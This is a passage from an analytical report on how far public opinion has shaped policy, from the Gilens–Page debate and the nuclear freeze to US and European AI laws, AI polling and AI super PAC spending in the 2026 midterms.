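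### The dispute over the flat line

Bashir's main objection was that the method could find almost no influence for average citizens even when they had a substantial amount. He generated artificial data with the same correlations as the real data but gave average citizens a true weight of about 0.4, more than half the weight of the elite. In over a fifth of the trials, the method still estimated their weight at essentially zero. Gilens (2016) replied that the simulation was flawed and that there was no prior reason to doubt the published margins of error, which put the weight of average citizens between about −0.13 and 0.19 and would rule out 0.4. In Bashir's simulation, however, margins of this kind missed the true value far too often. Bashir also noted that the 1,779 cases include at least nine questions about the NAFTA trade agreement, each counted as a separate victory for the wealthy.

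Branham and colleagues studied 185 disputes over policy between the rich and the middle class. The rich won 98 and the middle class won 87, but 67 of the middle class's wins came from blocking changes it opposed. Changes that only the rich favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle class favoured. Proposals that only the poor favoured passed 19% of the time, slightly less often than proposals that no group's majority favoured, although that difference could be due to chance.

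They also found that the rich mattered more when both groups were on the same side. Among proposals that both favoured, 44% passed if the rich were keener and 35% if the middle was. This fits Gilens and Page's findings, but it is a less alarming kind of inequality than a government overruling the majority on behalf of the rich. The groups also agree less on some issues than on others. In *Who Gets Represented?*, Enns and Wlezien reported a gap of more than 30 points between the views of people with high and low incomes on welfare, with middle-income people much closer to those with high incomes.

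Enns argued that middle-income Americans should be about as satisfied with policy as the affluent, because both groups tend to want the same things. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting what you want is different from having influence, and that middle-income Americans got too little of what they wanted to be satisfied. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that he had compared the two groups' satisfaction and had never claimed that either was satisfied. He thought that party mattered more, and that strong Democrats with middle incomes had good reason to be unhappy with policy between 2000 and 2004.

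In the 2026 paper that traced the flat line partly to Simpson's paradox, Enns also found that policy followed the preferences of the public as a whole, even after he accounted for business and mass-membership groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman, questioning Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), doubted that the political conclusion had changed much, because he found it hard to imagine that influence didn't rise steeply between the 90th percentile of income and the very top. Enns agreed about the very top but replied that Gilens's data don't cover those people.

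Given these criticisms, the claim that average citizens have almost no influence looks too strong, but the evidence doesn't show that everyone has equal influence.

### Unequal responsiveness in Europe

Several studies have found that policy also follows the opinions of richer people more closely in European countries where private money plays a smaller part in politics, which suggests that the cost of campaigns may not fully explain why rich Americans get their way. Wouter Schakel, in *Unequal Policy Responsiveness in the Netherlands* (2021), compared opinion on 291 proposals with Dutch policy between 1979 and 2012 and found much stronger responsiveness to people with high incomes. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer reached a similar conclusion for Germany in *Not Just Money* (2021), and Ruben Mathisen did so for Norway in *Affluence and Influence in a Social Democracy* (2023).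 Campaign donations can hardly explain the Norwegian result. One alternative is that legislators, who are mostly well educated and well paid, have similar views to their better-off constituents.

Other work points to a smaller gap. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared many European countries and concluded, in the words of their title, that *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*. Some research on taxes and welfare in wealthy democracies finds that governments mostly serve the economic interests of the middle class. Enns listed Schakel and Mathisen among researchers who followed Gilens in analysing proposals on which income groups differ, so the large gaps reported in the Dutch and Norwegian data deserve the same caution as the American ones until someone reanalyses the data in a way that avoids Simpson's paradox.

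### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that the balance of influence between business and the public depends mostly on how much attention voters pay. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. A hostile takeover is the purchase of a company against its managers' wishes. Managers often lose their jobs afterwards, so they cared a great deal about these rules, while most voters had never thought about them.

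Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted. Mastering a technical subject would win politicians no votes, so they deferred to people who already understood it. Managers sat on the expert committees and informal working groups that did much of the work, and journalists often relied on the same managers to explain what was at stake. He called this quiet politics. Executive pay was also a technical matter of corporate law, but it made voters angry, and managers had a harder time getting the rules they wanted. When voters are paying attention to an issue, a politician can lose votes by deferring to business, and a rival can win them by promising to act.

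The theory predicts that public opinion will matter more as salience rises, and several studies support this. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies across the 50 American states. States with more support for a policy were more likely to have it, but policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Salience was one of the main factors that improved the match. The political scientist Mark Smith, whose work Gilens and Page describe, studied 2,364 issues over four decades. On each, the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position and business was largely united. He found that issues that united business were often highly visible, and that the Chamber's success on them depended heavily on elections and the public mood.

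Pollsters tend to ask about issues already in the news, so studies based on polls leave out most quiet politics. Burstein, a sociologist, avoided this by drawing policy proposals at random rather than relying on those chosen by pollsters or interest groups. His results support the view that opinion doesn't influence policy on every issue. The selection of issues also raises a problem for Culpepper's argument. The proposals that Gilens and Page studied were prominent enough for a national poll, yet they found almost no independent influence for the average citizen. Either their estimate is too low or a poll question is a poor sign that voters care about an issue, and both may well be true. People can give a pollster an opinion about a trade bill and forget it by the next day.

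### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s tested how much a large and attentive majority could influence policy on a security technology. Weapons scientists had objected to particular bombs in 1945 and 1949, mostly in secret, but the freeze campaign appealed to voters. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, had proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify the other's compliance.

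The idea of a nuclear freeze spread through New England town meetings and then across the country. In June 1982, up to a million people attended a rally in New York. That autumn, voters in ten states considered freeze proposals and approved them in nine. Polls in 1983 put support at around 72% on average, with about 20% opposed. But support fell well below half when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up ahead. Many people wanted a freeze that worked as promised, and President Ronald Reagan argued that this one would lock in a Soviet advantage.

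Congress partly followed public support for a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. In May 1983, after elections in which Democrats gained seats, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, with an amendment under which the freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed. Three weeks later, it voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. The Senate voted 58 to 40 in October to set the freeze aside. In 1984, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze. Some voters evidently supported the freeze but voted for Reagan, who opposed it, because other things mattered more to them.

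The government never adopted a freeze, but Reagan's position changed. In April 1982, he said publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and in May he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. In January 1984, he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. In 1987, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of land-based missiles, which went further than a freeze would have for those weapons.

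Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Lawrence Wittner argued in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that protest in America and Europe had pushed a reluctant administration towards arms control. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, also thought the movement had hastened the talks. The evidence includes the later recollection of Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, that the White House had considered the freeze a threat to congressional funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. McFarlane had opposed the movement and had little reason to exaggerate its importance.

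Others think the cause was Reagan himself. In *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), Paul Lettow argued that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons long before the freeze movement existed. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer attributed the change of early 1984 largely to Reagan's alarm at how close the two countries seemed to have come to war in late 1983, when Soviet officials reportedly feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. Another possible explanation for the treaty is Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and made concessions that his predecessors had refused. By 1987, the American freeze campaign had lost most of its strength.

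The timing of events best supports the case that the movement had influence in the spring of 1982. Support for the freeze was growing fast, an election was six months away, and the administration had let more than a year pass without opening talks on long-range weapons. Reagan had already said he wanted reductions, so the movement probably affected the timing and tone more than the goal. The case for its influence on the 1987 treaty is weaker, because too many other things had changed by then. Anyone who treated the 72% as a forecast in 1982 would have wrongly expected a freeze.

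### When opinion has been a useful guide

Opinion has predicted policy best when it changed substantially and lastingly, voters cared about the issue, and the government could act alone. Defence spending around 1980 nearly met these conditions. Public demand for more spending didn't last, but the government raised the budget before it faded. Voters were also paying attention to the nuclear freeze, but it required Soviet agreement and the cooperation of a president who had rejected the idea.

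Even a clear majority usually changes the odds only modestly. In the data on 1,779 proposals, the government made 39% of the changes that majorities of both rich and middle-income people favoured and 23% of those that both opposed. About a third of all proposals succeeded, and a forecaster who gave every proposal that chance would have had a Brier score of 0.221. Knowing which side each majority was on would have improved the score to 0.215. Changes that at least 80% of the public wanted happened only 43% of the time, so even then it was safer to predict that a change would not happen.

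This bias towards the status quo means it matters whether the public wants a change or wants to stop one. The American system gives opponents many places to stop a proposal, so a majority can block a change much more easily than it can get one passed. People who want AI to slow down usually need a legislature to pass something new, while a company can start a larger training run without a vote. People who want to keep a data centre out of their county may only need local officials to refuse a permit.

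## Have AI laws and national strategies followed public opinion?

Most Americans want governments to pass new AI laws. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Among Republicans, 53% said "too little", as did 43% of people who expected AI to be very good for the country.

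*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten also lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Someone with both doubts might want regulation in general and still dislike any particular bill.

Most Americans still support AI rules when pollsters mention possible drawbacks. In a September 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But 79% also thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted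 to keep. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research reminded 2,702 registered voters that strict rules might make the US lose its lead over China. Most still preferred stricter rules, as Swartz reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

These attitudes have changed little in the years when legislators were writing AI laws. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center, which found the same 52% in June 2026. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found more change, with attitudes improving for two years and then cooling in 2026.

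### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute wants stronger safety rules, so its polls need more caution than Gallup's or Pew's. The results below come from its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in online panel, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The survey is useful mainly because the institute asked the same people about similar policies in different ways.

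| What voters considered | In favour of the restriction | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it (agree or disagree) | 82% | 8% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban, or compulsory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The restriction in the first row is narrower than the ban, but both would stop companies from building more capable systems until someone had shown those systems were safe. Campaigners and their opponents could therefore report support for a conditional halt as either four in five voters or one in five. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which probably inflates the 82%. The third row is closest to the choice legislators face, because they can usually pick something milder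 than a ban.

Support for a ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could instead choose a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety standards.

Polls on who should make the rules can also seem to contradict each other, because someone may want Congress to lead but want states to act until it does. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passed a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 52% wanted the federal government, not the states, to take the lead.

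### Safety, innovation and the better-off

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects a proposal's chance of being chosen.

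Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so those pairs can't show which aim people preferred. In the other pairs, respondents chose the safety proposal about six times in ten. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Part of the difference comes from the choice of countries, since the preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, modest in India, and too weak in China to rule out chance.

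Lundgren and Tallberg also compared "elite" respondents (those with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job) with everyone else. The elite group was less inclined to put safety ahead of innovation. It was also more in favour of having governments, rather than technology firms, write the rules, so its views didn't simply match the industry's.

Few of these people will vote on an AI law, and even fewer will authorise a training run. If legislators think like other well-paid professionals, the gap might help explain why laws are weaker than the public would like, but the survey didn't test that. Its questions also covered only uses of AI, and someone who wants safety to come first when the police use AI may have no view on how large a training run should be.

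Support for regulation doesn't seem to come from ignorance about AI. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, including one whose answer was Anthropic, favoured regulation more than people who didn't. The quiz was easy, though. Someone could pass it without knowing the difference between a law that makes companies publish their safety plans and one that lets a state block a model, a distinction that has mattered a great deal to legislators.

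### Does attention from the public reach legislators?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether members of Congress talk about AI when the public does. Schiff collected 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 messages about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to find the messages about ethics, innovation or competition with other countries, then compared the weekly totals.

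Members of Congress posted about seven messages on AI in an average week. In weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large rise, they posted about 1.5 more, an increase of 22%. The increase was 20% for messages about innovation and 13% for messages about ethics. The ethics result was not statistically significant, since chance would produce an association at least that strong about 15% of the time if there were no real link. Messages about international competition had almost no association with public posting. A second model, which predicted each week from the previous two, gave a similar pattern. In that model, public attention accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

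Schiff concluded that the public had no special influence when it raised ethical and social questions. His figures support a weaker claim, because 13% isn't far from 20% and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect. The trends are better evidence for his view. The share of Congress's AI messages about ethics grew from almost none to about half in three years, while the share of the public's rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have got most of their interest in ethics from somewhere else, perhaps researchers, campaigners or the press.

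People who use the hashtag #AI also aren't a cross-section of the public, and many probably work with AI or sell it. Schiff warned that outside events could have moved both groups. He measured attention, not positions. A senator who called for more AI research would count the same as one who called for strict limits, so a forecaster can't use the study to predict how either would vote.

*Responsiveness to a Digital Age*, a master's thesis from the University of Bergen, combined roll-call votes on AI in the European Parliament with opinion surveys and found no discernible effect of public opinion on how individual members voted. Their national parties mattered most. Smaller parties seemed more responsive to the public than larger ones, but this is one result from a master's thesis and needs repeating on other votes. Parties might also consider voters' views when they decide their positions,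 which a test of individual members would miss.

### Asking the public directly

Some governments invite the public to comment before they settle a policy. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations. Australia received 510 submissions about responsible AI in 2023. In 2024, the United States received 326 about AI models that anyone can download, and Colombia received 73 about its national AI roadmap. In each country, that was well under 0.01% of the population.

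Colombia allowed just over a week for comments and published the final roadmap six days after the deadline. The ministry said it had used relevant contributions, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes as coming from the public. Australia explained how comments had led it to set up a temporary expert group, which worked until September 2024. A US official said his agency had "listened to concerns", but the agency's report didn't show what difference those concerns had made.

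The American case shows why it is hard to tell whether comments had an effect. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the agency advised against restricting them for the time being. But many companies and researchers had asked for the same thing, and officials may have considered the comments even though the agency said nothing about them.

A government that follows its commenters may also move away from the wider public. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) reported that academics, firms and policy insiders sent most of the submissions. That matches the Colombian submissions, but individuals sent 74% of the American ones. Those individuals weren't typical Americans either, since very few people answer a federal notice with 52 sub-questions. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI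 safety guardrails* (2026), which surveyed a broader sample two years after that notice, 80% supported federal power to block a risky AI system.

Researchers have even less evidence for testing whether national AI strategies followed public opinion, because most countries have no record of what the public asked for. In *Missing Persons* (2023), Aaronson and another colleague examined the strategies of 68 countries and the European Union and concluded that officials had missed the chance to involve a broad section of the public.

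### Ten decisions compared

Laws and orders leave a clearer record. In the table below, the public counts as "for" or "against" if at least half of respondents took that side in a poll on the proposal. If no poll asked about the proposal, the table uses the closest general question. Industry's position is the one most trade associations and frontier labs that spoke publicly took, and "split" means they were divided. The last column shows whose preferred direction the outcome followed, even if that side got less than it asked for.

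| Decision | Majority opinion | Industry | What happened | Outcome favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | For | Mostly against | The governor vetoed it | Industry |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (July 2025) | Against | Mostly for | The Senate removed it from a bill, 99–1 | Public |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | For | Split | The governor signed it | Public and some labs |
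| Executive order against state AI laws (December 2025) | Against | Mostly for | The president signed it | Industry |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | For | Mostly against the first version, with some labs for the final one | The governor signed it in return for a weaker version | Public and some labs |
| Colorado's AI Act (May 2026) | For keeping AI rules | Against | The state replaced it with a weaker law | Industry |
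| Connecticut's SB 5 (2026) | For | Against | The governor signed it | Public |
| EU duties for high-risk AI (July 2026) | For putting safety first, in Germany | For a delay | The EU postponed them | Industry |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | For compulsory rules | For voluntary ones | Six companies made voluntary commitments | Industry |
| UK law on frontier AI (to September 2026) | For | Unclear | The government introduced no bill | Not coded |

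The public and industry clearly disagreed in seven of these cases, and industry prevailed in five of them. That isn't strong evidence of industry power, because if coin tosses had decided the outcomes, industry would have prevailed in at least five of the seven about 23% of the time. The cases are also famous rather than randomly sampled, and the same president was behind both the executive order and the Accord. On SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the public and some of the leading labs agreed, so neither law shows that public opinion prevailed over the industry.

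Some of the majorities are also unreliable. For Colorado, Connecticut, the EU and the UK, they come from general questions about AI regulation, and most respondents had probably never heard of the law. Even a poll on a specific bill can mislead. Polls by supporters of SB 1047 found that most Californian voters were in favour, but a California Chamber of Commerce poll that described it as creating a new state agency and fines for startups found more voters opposed than in favour.

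### Does opinion predict that a law will pass?

The fact that 65% want more regulation is a poor guide to whether a given AI bill will pass, because most bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By comparison, about a third of the proposals in Gilens and Page's data succeeded.

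California best shows what opinion leaves unexplained, because Governor Gavin Newsom decided on two bills by the same senator a year apart. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, pay for outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and allowed the state to sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs asked Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it in September 2024, the same month that a YouGov poll found 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

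In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it, but several trade associations didn't. Public support for regulation was high both times, so it can't explain why he rejected the first bill and signed the second. The difference in what the bills required is a better explanation.

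SB 1047 had passed both chambers of the legislature comfortably, so opinion was a better guide to the actions of California's legislators than to those of its governor. Similarly, New York's legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only with changes that brought it close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended act.

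Not every state has a legislature that follows public opinion and a cautious governor. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the technology association asked him to veto it. In Colorado, legislators themselves replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a law that relies on notices to the public. A privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the old act, but no court had ruled.

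The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium appears to be the clearest case of a decision that matched public opinion. A majority of the public wanted states to keep some power over AI, while much of the industry wanted Congress to take it away. But not all 99 senators shared the majority's view. Ted Cruz had championed the moratorium and voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Many Republican governors had objected to losing their authority, and child-safety groups had also campaigned against the moratorium. How much ordinary voters' views added to that pressure is unclear without evidence from inside the Senate. The majority also needed the Senate only to block a change, not to pass one.

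Five months later, President Trump pursued the same goal without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a forecast of presidential action based on public opposition to preemption would have been wrong.

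### Does opinion predict how strict a law will be?

A transparency duty requires a company to tell regulators or the public what it is doing. A limit on capability stops the company from training or releasing a model, at least until it meets some condition. The public supports both. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted companies to disclose safety test results, slightly more than the 80% who wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

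SB 53 and the final RAISE Act mainly require transparency, and none of the laws in the table caps the size of a training run or requires a company to wait before starting one. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act came closest to a limit, since each could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. Neither became law in that form. Support in polls can't easily explain how strict the laws were, because only nine points separated the policies that passed from those that didn't.

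One reason is that disclosure costs a lab much less than delaying a release. A company that already writes a safety plan can publish it and keep training. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published plan, so transparency laws can have some force, but that fine is very small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Published plans might also lead to stricter rules later by giving regulators new evidence.

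Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, so legislators could have followed public opinion without passing a ban. But those standards would have required companies to build in protections against bioweapons and loss of human control, which goes well beyond publishing a plan.

Independent testing is stricter than disclosure but less strict than a limit. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% the company itself. Two Californian bills proposed ways to organise such checks. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed private bodies that would certify AI developers and give them a defence against some lawsuits. Support for independent tests doesn't show that the public wants developers to get legal protection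 in return for certification, so these polls don't justify including either bill in the table.

The White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, involved a similar trade-off between checks and compulsion. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The public and the companies agreed on outside auditors, but no court can enforce the Accord. Three months before the signing, the AI Policy Institute had found that voters preferred compulsory government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

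Europe began with stricter rules and then postponed some of them. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. Dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in 2025, and the EU later moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These rules mainly cover how AI is used, so the delay probably has little direct effect on how fast labs train new models.

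Before the 2024 election, the UK Labour Party promised to bring in binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. British respondents were among the most supportive of regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill to introduce these rules, and ministers never had to reject the idea in a vote.

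### Congress by December 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the start of December, when Keith (2026) reported on the debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The most prominent bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

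The version they introduced in July covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly the scale of the largest models. It would have stopped states from adding new duties for these developers on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Either version is closer to public opinion than the executive order was, because half of voters wanted states to regulate until Congress acted, and the bill would at least put federal rules in place, though mostly on transparency.

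Other proposals go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described bipartisan support for ideas ranging from compulsory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% of voters supported an off switch for the most powerful systems, although the pollsters didn't say how it would work or what it would cost.

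Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Unless many Republicans join the Democrats, Trump's view will be a better guide to whether a strict federal law passes than public opinion, in which 65% say the government has done too little.

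## Can voters slow AI through elections and votes on data centres?

Americans can replace the politicians who write AI laws, and in some towns they can decide whether a company may build a data centre, although they can't vote on who runs a frontier lab. They used both powers on 3 November 2026, in the midterm elections for Congress and many state and local offices. Polls had already shown that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and the elections tested whether they cared enough for it to affect their votes.

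### How much did AI matter to voters?

In NBC News' exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also described data centres as a major factor for over half of voters. That isn't independent confirmation, because the research firm SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of media outlets that included the major television networks, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. In the same polls, nearly nine in ten voters said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor.

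When other pollsters asked voters to choose between issues or rank them, AI came near the bottom. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, collected two of these results. Mills (2026) reported a third, from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

| Poll | What voters said about each issue | Result for AI and data centres |
|---|---|---|
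| NBC News exit poll | How much it mattered to their vote | Crucial for 23%, major for 33% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Whether it was the most important one | Under 1% |
| Gallup | How it ranked among 11 issues | 10th, ahead of climate change |
| Cygnal, after the election | Whether it drove their vote | 1%, the lowest of any option |

These results are compatible because a voter who rates issues separately can call many of them major, but can name only one as the most important. NBC also asked about the most important issue facing the country, but AI wasn't among the six options it offered, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026).

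Voters who called data centres "crucial" didn't necessarily change their vote because of them. A lifelong Democrat in Ohio might sincerely tell an interviewer that data centres were crucial, even though she would have voted for the Democrat anyway. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

The Cato Institute noted that voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely to back Democrats. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or people who already supported Democrats may have been readier to name an issue their candidates kept talking about. Differences between states don't show which explanation is right. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate seat, made data centres central to his campaign and called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Yet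 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, close to the 56% nationally, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi, which suggests his campaign didn't make the issue matter more to voters.

Opposition to Trump is a simpler explanation for the Democrats' victory. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", whose tariffs most voters thought had hurt the economy. In the NBC poll, 63% disapproved of how he was doing his job, and 44% said opposing him was one reason they voted as they did for the House. The exit polls support CBS's reading better than that of Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, who thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump (Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). To find out how many votes AI changed, researchers would have to interview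 the same people several times during a campaign, or compare similar districts where candidates of the same party took different positions on AI.

Without that evidence, some politicians acted as if they could lose their jobs over the issue. The Republican committee for Senate campaigns had warned earlier in the year that data centres were an "anchor" around Husted's neck. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills, took this as a sign of public resistance, though he hadn't seen either governor's internal polls. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. The best evidence that the issue became more prominent is therefore how politicians behaved before the election, and the results are weaker evidence.

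### What the AI super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to it, on condition that the money not go to elections. People who had made money from AI were funding both sides, so a win for either wouldn't show that the public had beaten the industry.

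Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, NDTV Profit reported. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided at the time. The success rates were 59% and 85%, but the difference is very weak evidence of which network had more influence.

Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, so its number of wins isn't a fair test of its influence. If a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, about 43 should win even if it spends nothing. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report relayed by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One was Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South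 Carolina despite more than $4.1 million from the network. Those losses aren't a fair test either, because Republicans were losing across the country that year, including several backed by Public First.

The two networks spent $21.3 million on one Democratic primary in Manhattan, more than on any other race and 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first target. In June, he lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

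Bores's defeat is only weak evidence that proposing AI rules is politically risky. Public First's network spent about $13 million supporting him, more than the roughly $8 million Leading the Future spent opposing him, according to HR NEWS (2026). Lasher had the support of Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million on him. Bores thought the attacks had drawn attention to AI. He may be right, but nobody can say how he would have done without them.

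After the primaries, the two AI-linked political networks kept most of their money out of close races. Sledge analysed federal spending records and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. The people Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future instead said money does more in primaries, where it can help make a candidate known and shape the candidate's views on AI.

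Both explanations fit the totals. A budget from before June would show whether the network had always meant to concentrate on primaries. Some of its donors seem to have had second thoughts. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after the Bores race, and the investor Ron Conway said in October that he wouldn't give again. The size of the retreat also depends on which groups are counted. CNBC included more groups that favour stronger safeguards, and its analysis, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, put their spending on the general election at $6.9 million. Sledge put spending by Public First's network at $1.1 million.

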